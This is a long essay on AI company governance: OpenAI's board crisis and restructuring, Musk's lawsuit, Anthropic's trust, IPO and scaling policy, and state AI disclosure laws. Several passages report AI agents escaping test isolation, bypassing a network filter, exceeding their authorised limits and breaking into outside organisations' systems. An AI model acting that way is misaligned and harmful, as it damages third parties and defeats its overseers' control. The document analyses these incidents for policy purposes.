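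On Tuesday Microsoft's chief technology officer promised to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined Microsoft. Late that night the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

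The staff were about to sell some of their shares at the $80 billion valuation. An employee whose stake had been worth $700,000 a year earlier could now expect about $1.9 million for it, but probably not if the company fell apart. Leaving for Microsoft would also have meant giving up the sale, so Microsoft's promise to match their pay made the staff's threat to leave much more believable. The directors had no comparable threat. If they had kept their seats and the staff had left, they would have had some 70 employees and a hostile supplier of computing power.

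### Why the board lost

The directors may simply have handled the dismissal badly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The reviewers found that the old board had acted within its authority and had dismissed Altman because it lost trust in him, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. But the board had rushed, warned none of the important outsiders and given Altman no chance to respond, and it had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. The people who had won the dispute commissioned this review, and only the summary is public. Toner later gave a harsher account of Altman, saying that he had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

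A better explanation might have kept some employees on the board's side, but the people who knew most about its complaints also signed the letter. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had been "creating chaos" and deceiving senior leaders, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. She had still wanted him to stay, because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The board's clumsiness explains how quickly it lost better than why it lost, since a careful board would still have faced a rich partner that could hire everyone.

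In a December 2023 article for *Harvard Business Review*, which Matteo Gatti reviewed for Jotwell, the law professor Roberto Tallarita argues that although Microsoft's investment gave it no formal say over OpenAI's board, hiring Altman and his team would have amounted to buying the company without paying its shareholders. He adds that if a company could perfectly bind itself not to chase profit, investors would fund less scrupulous competitors instead. He wants companies to keep experimenting with their boards, for example by appointing directors who think differently from one another and rewarding serious debate. But he concludes that governments must control the most extreme risks themselves, with the kind of rules they apply to nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. He also doubts that control over a company's assets would help much once an AI system had become uncontrollable.

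Gatti thinks the remaining option for corporate governance is to write more specific duties into companies' contracts and charters. He worries about who would draft them, because corporate lawyers answer to the managers and investors who pay them.

So the crisis supports the market account, but mainly for the markets in labour and capital. Competition for customers mattered indirectly, because it made OpenAI's researchers valuable to Microsoft. A rule about testing before release would not have saved the 2023 board, whose dispute was about a person. But unlike OpenAI's mission, which bound only OpenAI, a rule covering every frontier developer would also have applied to the new team at Microsoft, so staff could not have escaped it by changing employers.

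The outcome also affected who ran safety at OpenAI. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the control of future AI systems, left the company. Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Later that month the board set up a safety and security committee to make recommendations to the full board, with Altman as one of its four members (OpenAI, 2024). Altman later left the committee, and in September 2024 the board gave it more authority.

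### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

Pressure to change the structure had begun before the crisis. In February 2022 Altman sent Microsoft plans that included taking formal control away from the nonprofit. The stated reason was tax risk, since American charities may not be run for private benefit. By late 2024 investors were also pushing for change, and had put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to a funding round of up to $40 billion, but could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

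OpenAI (2024) presented its restructuring as a way to fund the nonprofit better and serve the mission over the long term. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, also examined the plan. Both supervise charities, and in Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the two officials prompted the decision to keep nonprofit control. OpenAI also credited its talks with them.

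OpenAI removed its profit caps, explaining that they had made sense when a single developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a field with many strong companies. The company thus attributed the change to competition, although it had other reasons to want uncapped investment. When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the business, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors received the rest. Microsoft's stake was worth well over the $92 billion to which its caps had originally added up. The first figure is the value of a stake and the second a limit on payouts over many years, but the comparison suggests that the old caps would eventually have limited what Microsoft received.

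Charity law therefore blocked the transfer of control that investors and managers had wanted, but let them remove the limit on profit. This shows that market pressure does not always override the law. The attorneys general succeeded where the 2023 board had failed partly because employees could not defeat them by resigning and because investors needed the deal to close.

### What the attorneys general won

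The fullest public statement of the terms is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware announced largely the same commitments.

| Question | Term | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the business's directors? | The Foundation alone appoints them, and it can remove them | The Foundation's board can choose to give up the special shares that carry this power |
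| When does safety come before shareholders? | On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission | Other decisions, such as budgets, follow the ordinary PBC rule of balancing |
| What can the safety committee stop? | It can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The text names releases and does not expressly mention halting training |
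| Who sits on both boards? | The committee's chair serves only on the Foundation's board, and a second such director had to follow within a year | The other directors can serve on both |
| What can California do? | It gets 21 days' notice of a change of control, of mission or of the Foundation's rights, and can take disputes to a San Francisco court | Notice is not a veto |

The strongest term covers safety decisions, in which directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". An ordinary PBC board could weigh three more months of testing against lost revenue, but OpenAI's directors could not. Competition could still affect their decision, because they could argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead and that an early release therefore served the mission.

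The Foundation's finances also work against the committee, because they give the people who appoint the directors a reason to dislike delays. The Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI, and it will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. If halting a release cut the company's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion at the 2025 valuation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) describes this link to the company's value as a strength, because a more successful business gives the Foundation more to spend on charity, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience.

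### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, sued in federal court in August 2024 to enforce its original promises. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use a gift for the purpose the donor attached to it, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

Musk had some striking evidence for his lawsuit against OpenAI's restructuring. In September 2017 he had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about that structure. Two months later Brockman wrote in his private notes, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". But Musk had considered running a for-profit OpenAI himself. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before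 trial because she thought it was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune (2025) reported that she offered a quick trial on the question.

OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing to sue because he had given the money away, partly through funds that legally owned it. Before the trial, the judge ruled that a donor keeps enough of an interest in a charity's purpose to enforce it, as the attorney general can. Her reasoning helps people who gave money for a stated purpose, but it would not help the hospital whose computers criminals had attacked with a model, because the hospital had given OpenAI nothing.

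The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, two days after Musk dropped his fraud claims. He asked for up to $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the conversion, although Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that the judge was reluctant to undo the work of public officials. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his gifts had come without conditions and that the company had restructured to compete with Google DeepMind.

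On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that both remaining claims had been filed too late. Under the verdict form, that finding ended their deliberations, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. They gave no further reasons, but Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit company in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

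Musk has announced an appeal, but a party usually cannot appeal until the court has decided every claim in the case, and this one still includes antitrust claims by Musk and xAI and counterclaims by OpenAI. Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that cites the court's filings and was online in October 2026, reports that the judge had not granted one and that Musk had filed no notice of appeal. She had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, and had doubted the antitrust claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. A separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies against OpenAI goes to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

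The suit also showed that courts enforce a founding mission slowly, if at all. It took 21 months to produce a ruling about dates, while a company may decide to release a model in weeks.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

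OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classified its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

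On 20 September, another agent bypassed a network filter during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

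This is the best evidence so far that a leading developer can restrain itself without a rule that binds its rivals. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, so OpenAI was giving up ground to competitors. Investors did not obviously punish it. The day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In 2026, OpenAI could evidently withstand market pressure for more than a few weeks, whatever its limit had been when it was smaller.

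The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back for the sake of outsiders. It acted after its agents had already broken into another company, when further incidents could have brought lawsuits and political trouble. Customers would also be afraid to use an agent that exceeds its authority. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts this kind of restraint, since a disaster would threaten the developer's own profits. Other companies also reported holding back. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta, an ordinary company without a public mission, had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

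It is also unclear how much the 2025 terms contributed. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the safety committee as having the final word on releases such as Astra. It adds that the committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September. The agents had caused trouble during testing and training, before any release, and the committee's express power to halt work is least certain at that stage.

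The Foundation has since strengthened the committee by appointing Paul Christiano in September. He helped develop a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and later worked on AI safety for the US government. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the business's board, so he appears to be the second separate director whom the attorneys general required by late October 2026. He fits Delaware's version of this requirement, but California's calls for a "current" director, which read literally means someone who was already on the board in 2025.

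OpenAI's *Our structure*, as it stood in November 2026, listed eleven Foundation directors, including Altman, and still gave the Foundation power to replace the business's board at any time. The terms have therefore held on paper for a year. But OpenAI has not reported the committee stopping a release that Altman and most of the staff wanted. If that happened, the committee would have firmer legal backing than the directors had in 2023, but employees would be as free to leave as they were then.

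## Anthropic and xAI: mission charters in a competitive market

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They incorporated it in Delaware as a public benefit corporation and later gave some control to outsiders who own no stake in it. Elon Musk registered xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and dropped the status about a year later. The law allowed both choices, so it cannot explain why the two companies chose differently.

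### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, at the close of a fundraising round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and rules that insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trustees lose no money if a delay cuts the company's value. They choose their own successors and hold one special share, which lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

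The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They also have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If Amodei refused his safety staff's request for three more months of testing, the trustees could advise the directors to intervene, or replace the directors.

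The trust has also been slow to use its power. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees four of the seven board seats. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, with the chief executive breaking ties. No law or competitor stopped the trustees from filling the seat.

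One of the five trustee seats was also empty in late October. The other four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. None made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. In a dispute over a technical risk, the trustees would have to rely heavily on the company's own experts.

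### Who votes now that the shares are listed

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Holder | Class | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust | One Class T share | Elects and removes a majority of directors (four of seven) and generally has no other vote | None |
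| The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | One Class F share | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the other three directors | None from this share |
| Staff other than the founders | Class E | A few narrow matters | None from these shares |
| The public | Class A | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Class N | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

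Staff and founders also own Class A shares. According to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has about 243 million, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a delayed release cut the share price by 1 percent, each founder would lose about $200 million on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and each founder's loss on the rest would be about $40 million.

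Under the trust's original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a failsafe that protects stockholders, and says that the required majority grows over time. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and staff together can overrule the trust after the share sale. Anthropic's employees would then have a lawful way to overrule the trust if the founders agreed, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign in 2023 to defeat their board.

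The founders' special share was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found no such share in the first, which left control with the trust. Neither Delaware law nor any rival forced the change. The change shows that the controllers wanted to keep the final say on most matters.

Anthropic warned public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. A hostile bidder therefore cannot buy control and drop the mission, which blocks one route to amoral drift. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the joint company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups elected in different years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A Delaware court let craigslist's owners keep the same defence.

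Google and Amazon have no votes at Anthropic, but they still have influence over it. Both are shareholders, suppliers and resellers of the company, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out. They resemble the "superstakeholders" described in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* because they hold large stakes and control the computing power that Anthropic needs. Google also competes directly with Anthropic.

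### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that reduced near-term shareholder value. Vonk (2026) reports in *Anthropic goes public* that the founders, in a letter attached to the prospectus, kept the option of moving more slowly for safety even if that put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They gave the example of a model they had at first held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. These statements further loosen the legal limit, because an investor who read them and bought shares anyway would find it hard to complain that the company had put safety before that year's profit.

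But Anthropic also told investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a model held back three months for testing would miss much of the period when it should earn the most. According to Mowshowitz, the company also claims it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow development on its own, because it thinks any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. Amodei had called for industry-wide coordination in September.

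Anthropic's finances suggest that it could survive a pause. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which takes its figures from the amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within a year, or about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter. But it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

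The amendments left the voting arrangements unchanged, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, at an offer price of $83. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of $91.6 billion for itself from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of non-voting shares to suppliers and partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its existing cash and the new money would cover more than three times the next year's commitments. Three months without a new model would not bankrupt the company, so how far competition limits its restraint now depends on how much ground its controllers are prepared to lose to competitors.

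On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is hard to reconcile with a policy of not slowing down unilaterally, unless he meant delaying particular models that the company itself judged unsafe rather than slowing its overall pace. Outsiders cannot enforce either statement.

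Anthropic's interests give it one reason to want rules that apply to every AI company. It warned that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless rival's mistake can therefore hurt a careful developer, a market problem that no change to Anthropic's charter would solve.

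### Ben and Jerry's risk

Fried and Reiter describe "Ben and Jerry's risk," the danger that the people who guard a company's mission will wreck its value for investors. This is the opposite of the worry discussed so far, that investors will overpower the mission.

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states pulled pension money out of Unilever. The board members bore almost none of that cost. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, and its trustees would also bear none of the cost if directors they had chosen held back a profitable model.

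In the Ben & Jerry's case, however, the owner, Unilever, sold the Israeli business to its local licensee in 2022 over the independent board's objections. Anthropic's founders and staff have a more direct remedy if they can overrule the trust, and the founders have billions of dollars at stake. Public investors would rely on the founders to protect them, since they cannot protect themselves with their own votes.

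Investors also keep some legal protection, because Delaware's balancing duty requires the directors whom the trust elects to weigh stockholders' financial interests. Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, anyone who holds at least $2 million of its shares, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, can sue to enforce that duty. A stockholder who cares about safety can use the same rule to sue for more restraint. In either case, the court would review the directors' balancing decisions under Delaware's lenient standard.

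The share sale is another reply. Buyers knew about the trust, paid more than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed, and then bid the opening price up to $111.50. The price is consistent with two explanations. Buyers may have trusted the trustees' judgment, or they may have assumed that the trustees would never use their power against the founders, which would be bad news for anyone who hopes that the trust will restrain the company.

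Restraint means some loss to investors. The Ben and Jerry's risk is a good objection to guardians who give up money without making anyone safer, and trustees without technical expertise might do that. A rule that named the required tests would leave trustees less room for such mistakes, and it would also apply to Google and Meta, which have no guardians.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic once placed stricter limits on itself. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic as saying the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outpaced its safeguards. Employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew do to him before he heard the sirens.

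Under Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Instead, the company promised to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for better safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. It also separated the precautions it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

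Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it made little sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

This is close to what the market account predicts. The new condition resembles the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leading team takes only as much care as its lead permits. But a company that wanted to go faster anyway would have given the same reason. Anthropic also said that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous and that it could not meet some of the strictest safeguards without help from others. Those reasons reflect the controllers' judgment of the policy. Nobody cited a shareholder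 lawsuit or a duty to maximise profit.

Anthropic had grown much richer since 2023 and was valued at $380 billion in the month it changed the policy. If money alone had determined how much restraint the market allowed, the company should have been able to exercise more than before. Its position in the race seems to have mattered more, since it had no safe lead and still needed large sums from investors.

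The trust did not prevent the change to the pledge, which the board approved, according to *Time*. The trust's appointees held no more than half of the board's seats in February, because Narasimhan had not yet joined. The trustees may have agreed with the company's reasoning. If so, a body chosen to resist commercial pressure had accepted that a company should not hold back alone, and only a rule binding rivals would have preserved the pledge to pause.

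Anthropic did accept a different commercial loss at about the same time. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dispute is among the risks listed for investors. Because competitors were ready to take the business, the refusal suggests that the restraint came from the will of those who control the company. It shows that the founders would give up some revenue even if rivals did not, though they declined to promise a halt to training.

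### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic still paused some of its work five months after it dropped the pledge. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests of their hacking skills, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted its external hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

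No statute required this, and the company's own policy no longer promised it. The directors had the same legal freedom in February and August, so the law does not explain the difference. The controllers acted because of what they had learned about their own models, and because they could face lawsuits and lose customers if it happened again.

The pauses also disrupted Anthropic's business fairly little. They covered one kind of testing and one part of training, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the post and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. OpenAI had interrupted some of its own training in August, so a rival was slowing down too. The episode shows that the market allowed Anthropic to pause this kind of work for at least several weeks, but not that Anthropic would delay its main product for three months while everyone else went ahead.

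### xAI drops its benefit status

xAI had no trust, and its public purpose lasted about a year. As a Nevada benefit corporation, it had to pursue a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that the status had ended by 9 May 2024. At the time Musk was suing OpenAI in a California court for abandoning its own mission.

Neither Nevada law nor shareholder pressure explains why xAI gave up its benefit corporation status. The law allowed the change but did not pressure the company to make it. Benefit status had protected xAI's directors if they put safety before profit, and a private company under Musk's control faced little risk from its shareholders anyway.

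Investors may have pressed xAI to become an ordinary company, because it announced a $6 billion fundraising round later the same month. But Anthropic was raising billions of dollars as a PBC in the same period, including $4 billion from Amazon, so investors did not generally insist on an ordinary company. xAI had started later and was trying to catch up, which may have made it more eager to please them. Without a public explanation from Musk, the better guess is that xAI's controllers wanted the change. Musk could end the commitment because nobody independent had the power to preserve it.

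SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. In September Musk responded to Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development by posting "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. His agreement binds neither company, and xAI's charter no longer contains a mission that a stockholder could ask a court to enforce.

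## Mandatory disclosure of AI risks

xAI could drop its public mission by filing papers in Nevada, but changing its corporate form would not free it from a disclosure law. Such laws oblige developers to tell the public or the government about the dangers of their models. They apply to every competing developer above a certain size, so they are a mild kind of level-playing-field regulation. They are mild because the company still makes the decision. A developer that refuses its safety staff three more months of testing may release the model anyway, as long as it publishes what it tested and what it found.

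Supporters hope that readers of the report will make the early release expensive. In the two-firm game, racing earned each firm 1 more than restraint, whatever its rival did. Suppose customers learn that A raced while B held back, and they move business worth 1.5 from A to B. A now earns 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both firms held back. B also earns 2.5, more than the 2 it would get by joining the race, so restraint becomes the better choice for both firms. If customers move business worth only 0.5, both firms still race.

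### Who has to react

| Reader | Must know | Must want | Must be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Which supplier took more care | Safety enough to accept a higher price or a weaker model | Switch to a more careful supplier |
| Investors | How an accident would reduce profits | Long-run value, or less harm to their other holdings | Sell, vote or refuse new money |
| Staff | Which tests the company skipped | Safety more than a higher share price | Resign or report the problem without ruin |
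| Insurers | How likely claims are, and how large | To avoid paying them | Raise the premium, refuse cover or demand tests |
| Regulators | That something went wrong, while there is time to act | To enforce the law despite lobbying | Investigate, fine or stop the company |
| Plaintiffs and courts | What the company knew and when | Compensation or a change in conduct | Show that the company broke a legal duty |

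Disclosing a risk restrains an AI developer only if someone has both a reason to respond and enough influence to change what the developer does. A bank that buys an AI model has good reason to care whether it will leak the bank's files, but much less reason to care whether criminals could use it against a hospital that isn't a customer. Customers therefore reward the safety that protects them. The developer's insurer has a stronger interest in protecting the hospital, because it pays if the hospital sues successfully. But the insurer has few past accidents from which to calculate a premium, and a developer with as much cash as Anthropic can manage without insurance.

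### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It grew partly out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. The report argued that openness could improve accountability, competition and public trust, provided that outsiders could check companies' claims.

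*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. For xAI, that total now includes SpaceX's revenue.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments,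 their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act borrows most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The details below come from the bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026).

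| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
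| Registration | None | A statement of ownership every two years, with a fine of $1,000 a day for not filing |
| Who can sue for penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general |

New York also created an office in its financial regulator to run the law, and the large developers pay for the office. The office can write rules and consider asking for more information, so the law could become more demanding without another vote in the legislature.

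Neither law specifies when a model is too dangerous to release. Each developer writes its own thresholds and may loosen them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to violate. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, and the ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

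The penalties are small. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in less than ten minutes. Both states had considered larger penalties. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists a $10 million maximum among the provisions that legislators cut, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. A small fine may be enough to make a company file a document, since filing costs little, but it won't persuade a company to give up three months of sales.

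### The first year of SB 53

The large developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them, so much of the early compliance involved relabelling documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This separation limits the law's use against broken promises. The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, for example, was in the voluntary policy.

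The first public dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's framework. *Fortune* reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The group could not have made the accusation if OpenAI had not published its framework. But only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and no penalty appears to have followed.

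The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That position is easy to understand, because three of the four kinds of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Seven hundred agents had broken into another company, but nobody had died. The committee analysis shows that legislators had narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm. New York's definitions are nearly identical, so its shorter deadline would not have produced a report either.

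Since then, OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had already published detailed reports on its own incident, so the amendment would be less of a burden for it than for a rival that had published nothing. Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would also make disclosure mandatory. It would require developers to publish their safety plans and test summaries, but would give them 30 days to correct a violation.

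Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, because California's public records law does not cover the reports. The state's first anonymized summary is due in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the disclosure law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It also urges California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Even a perfect reporting rule would need officials who understood the reports, and a co-author of the study has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

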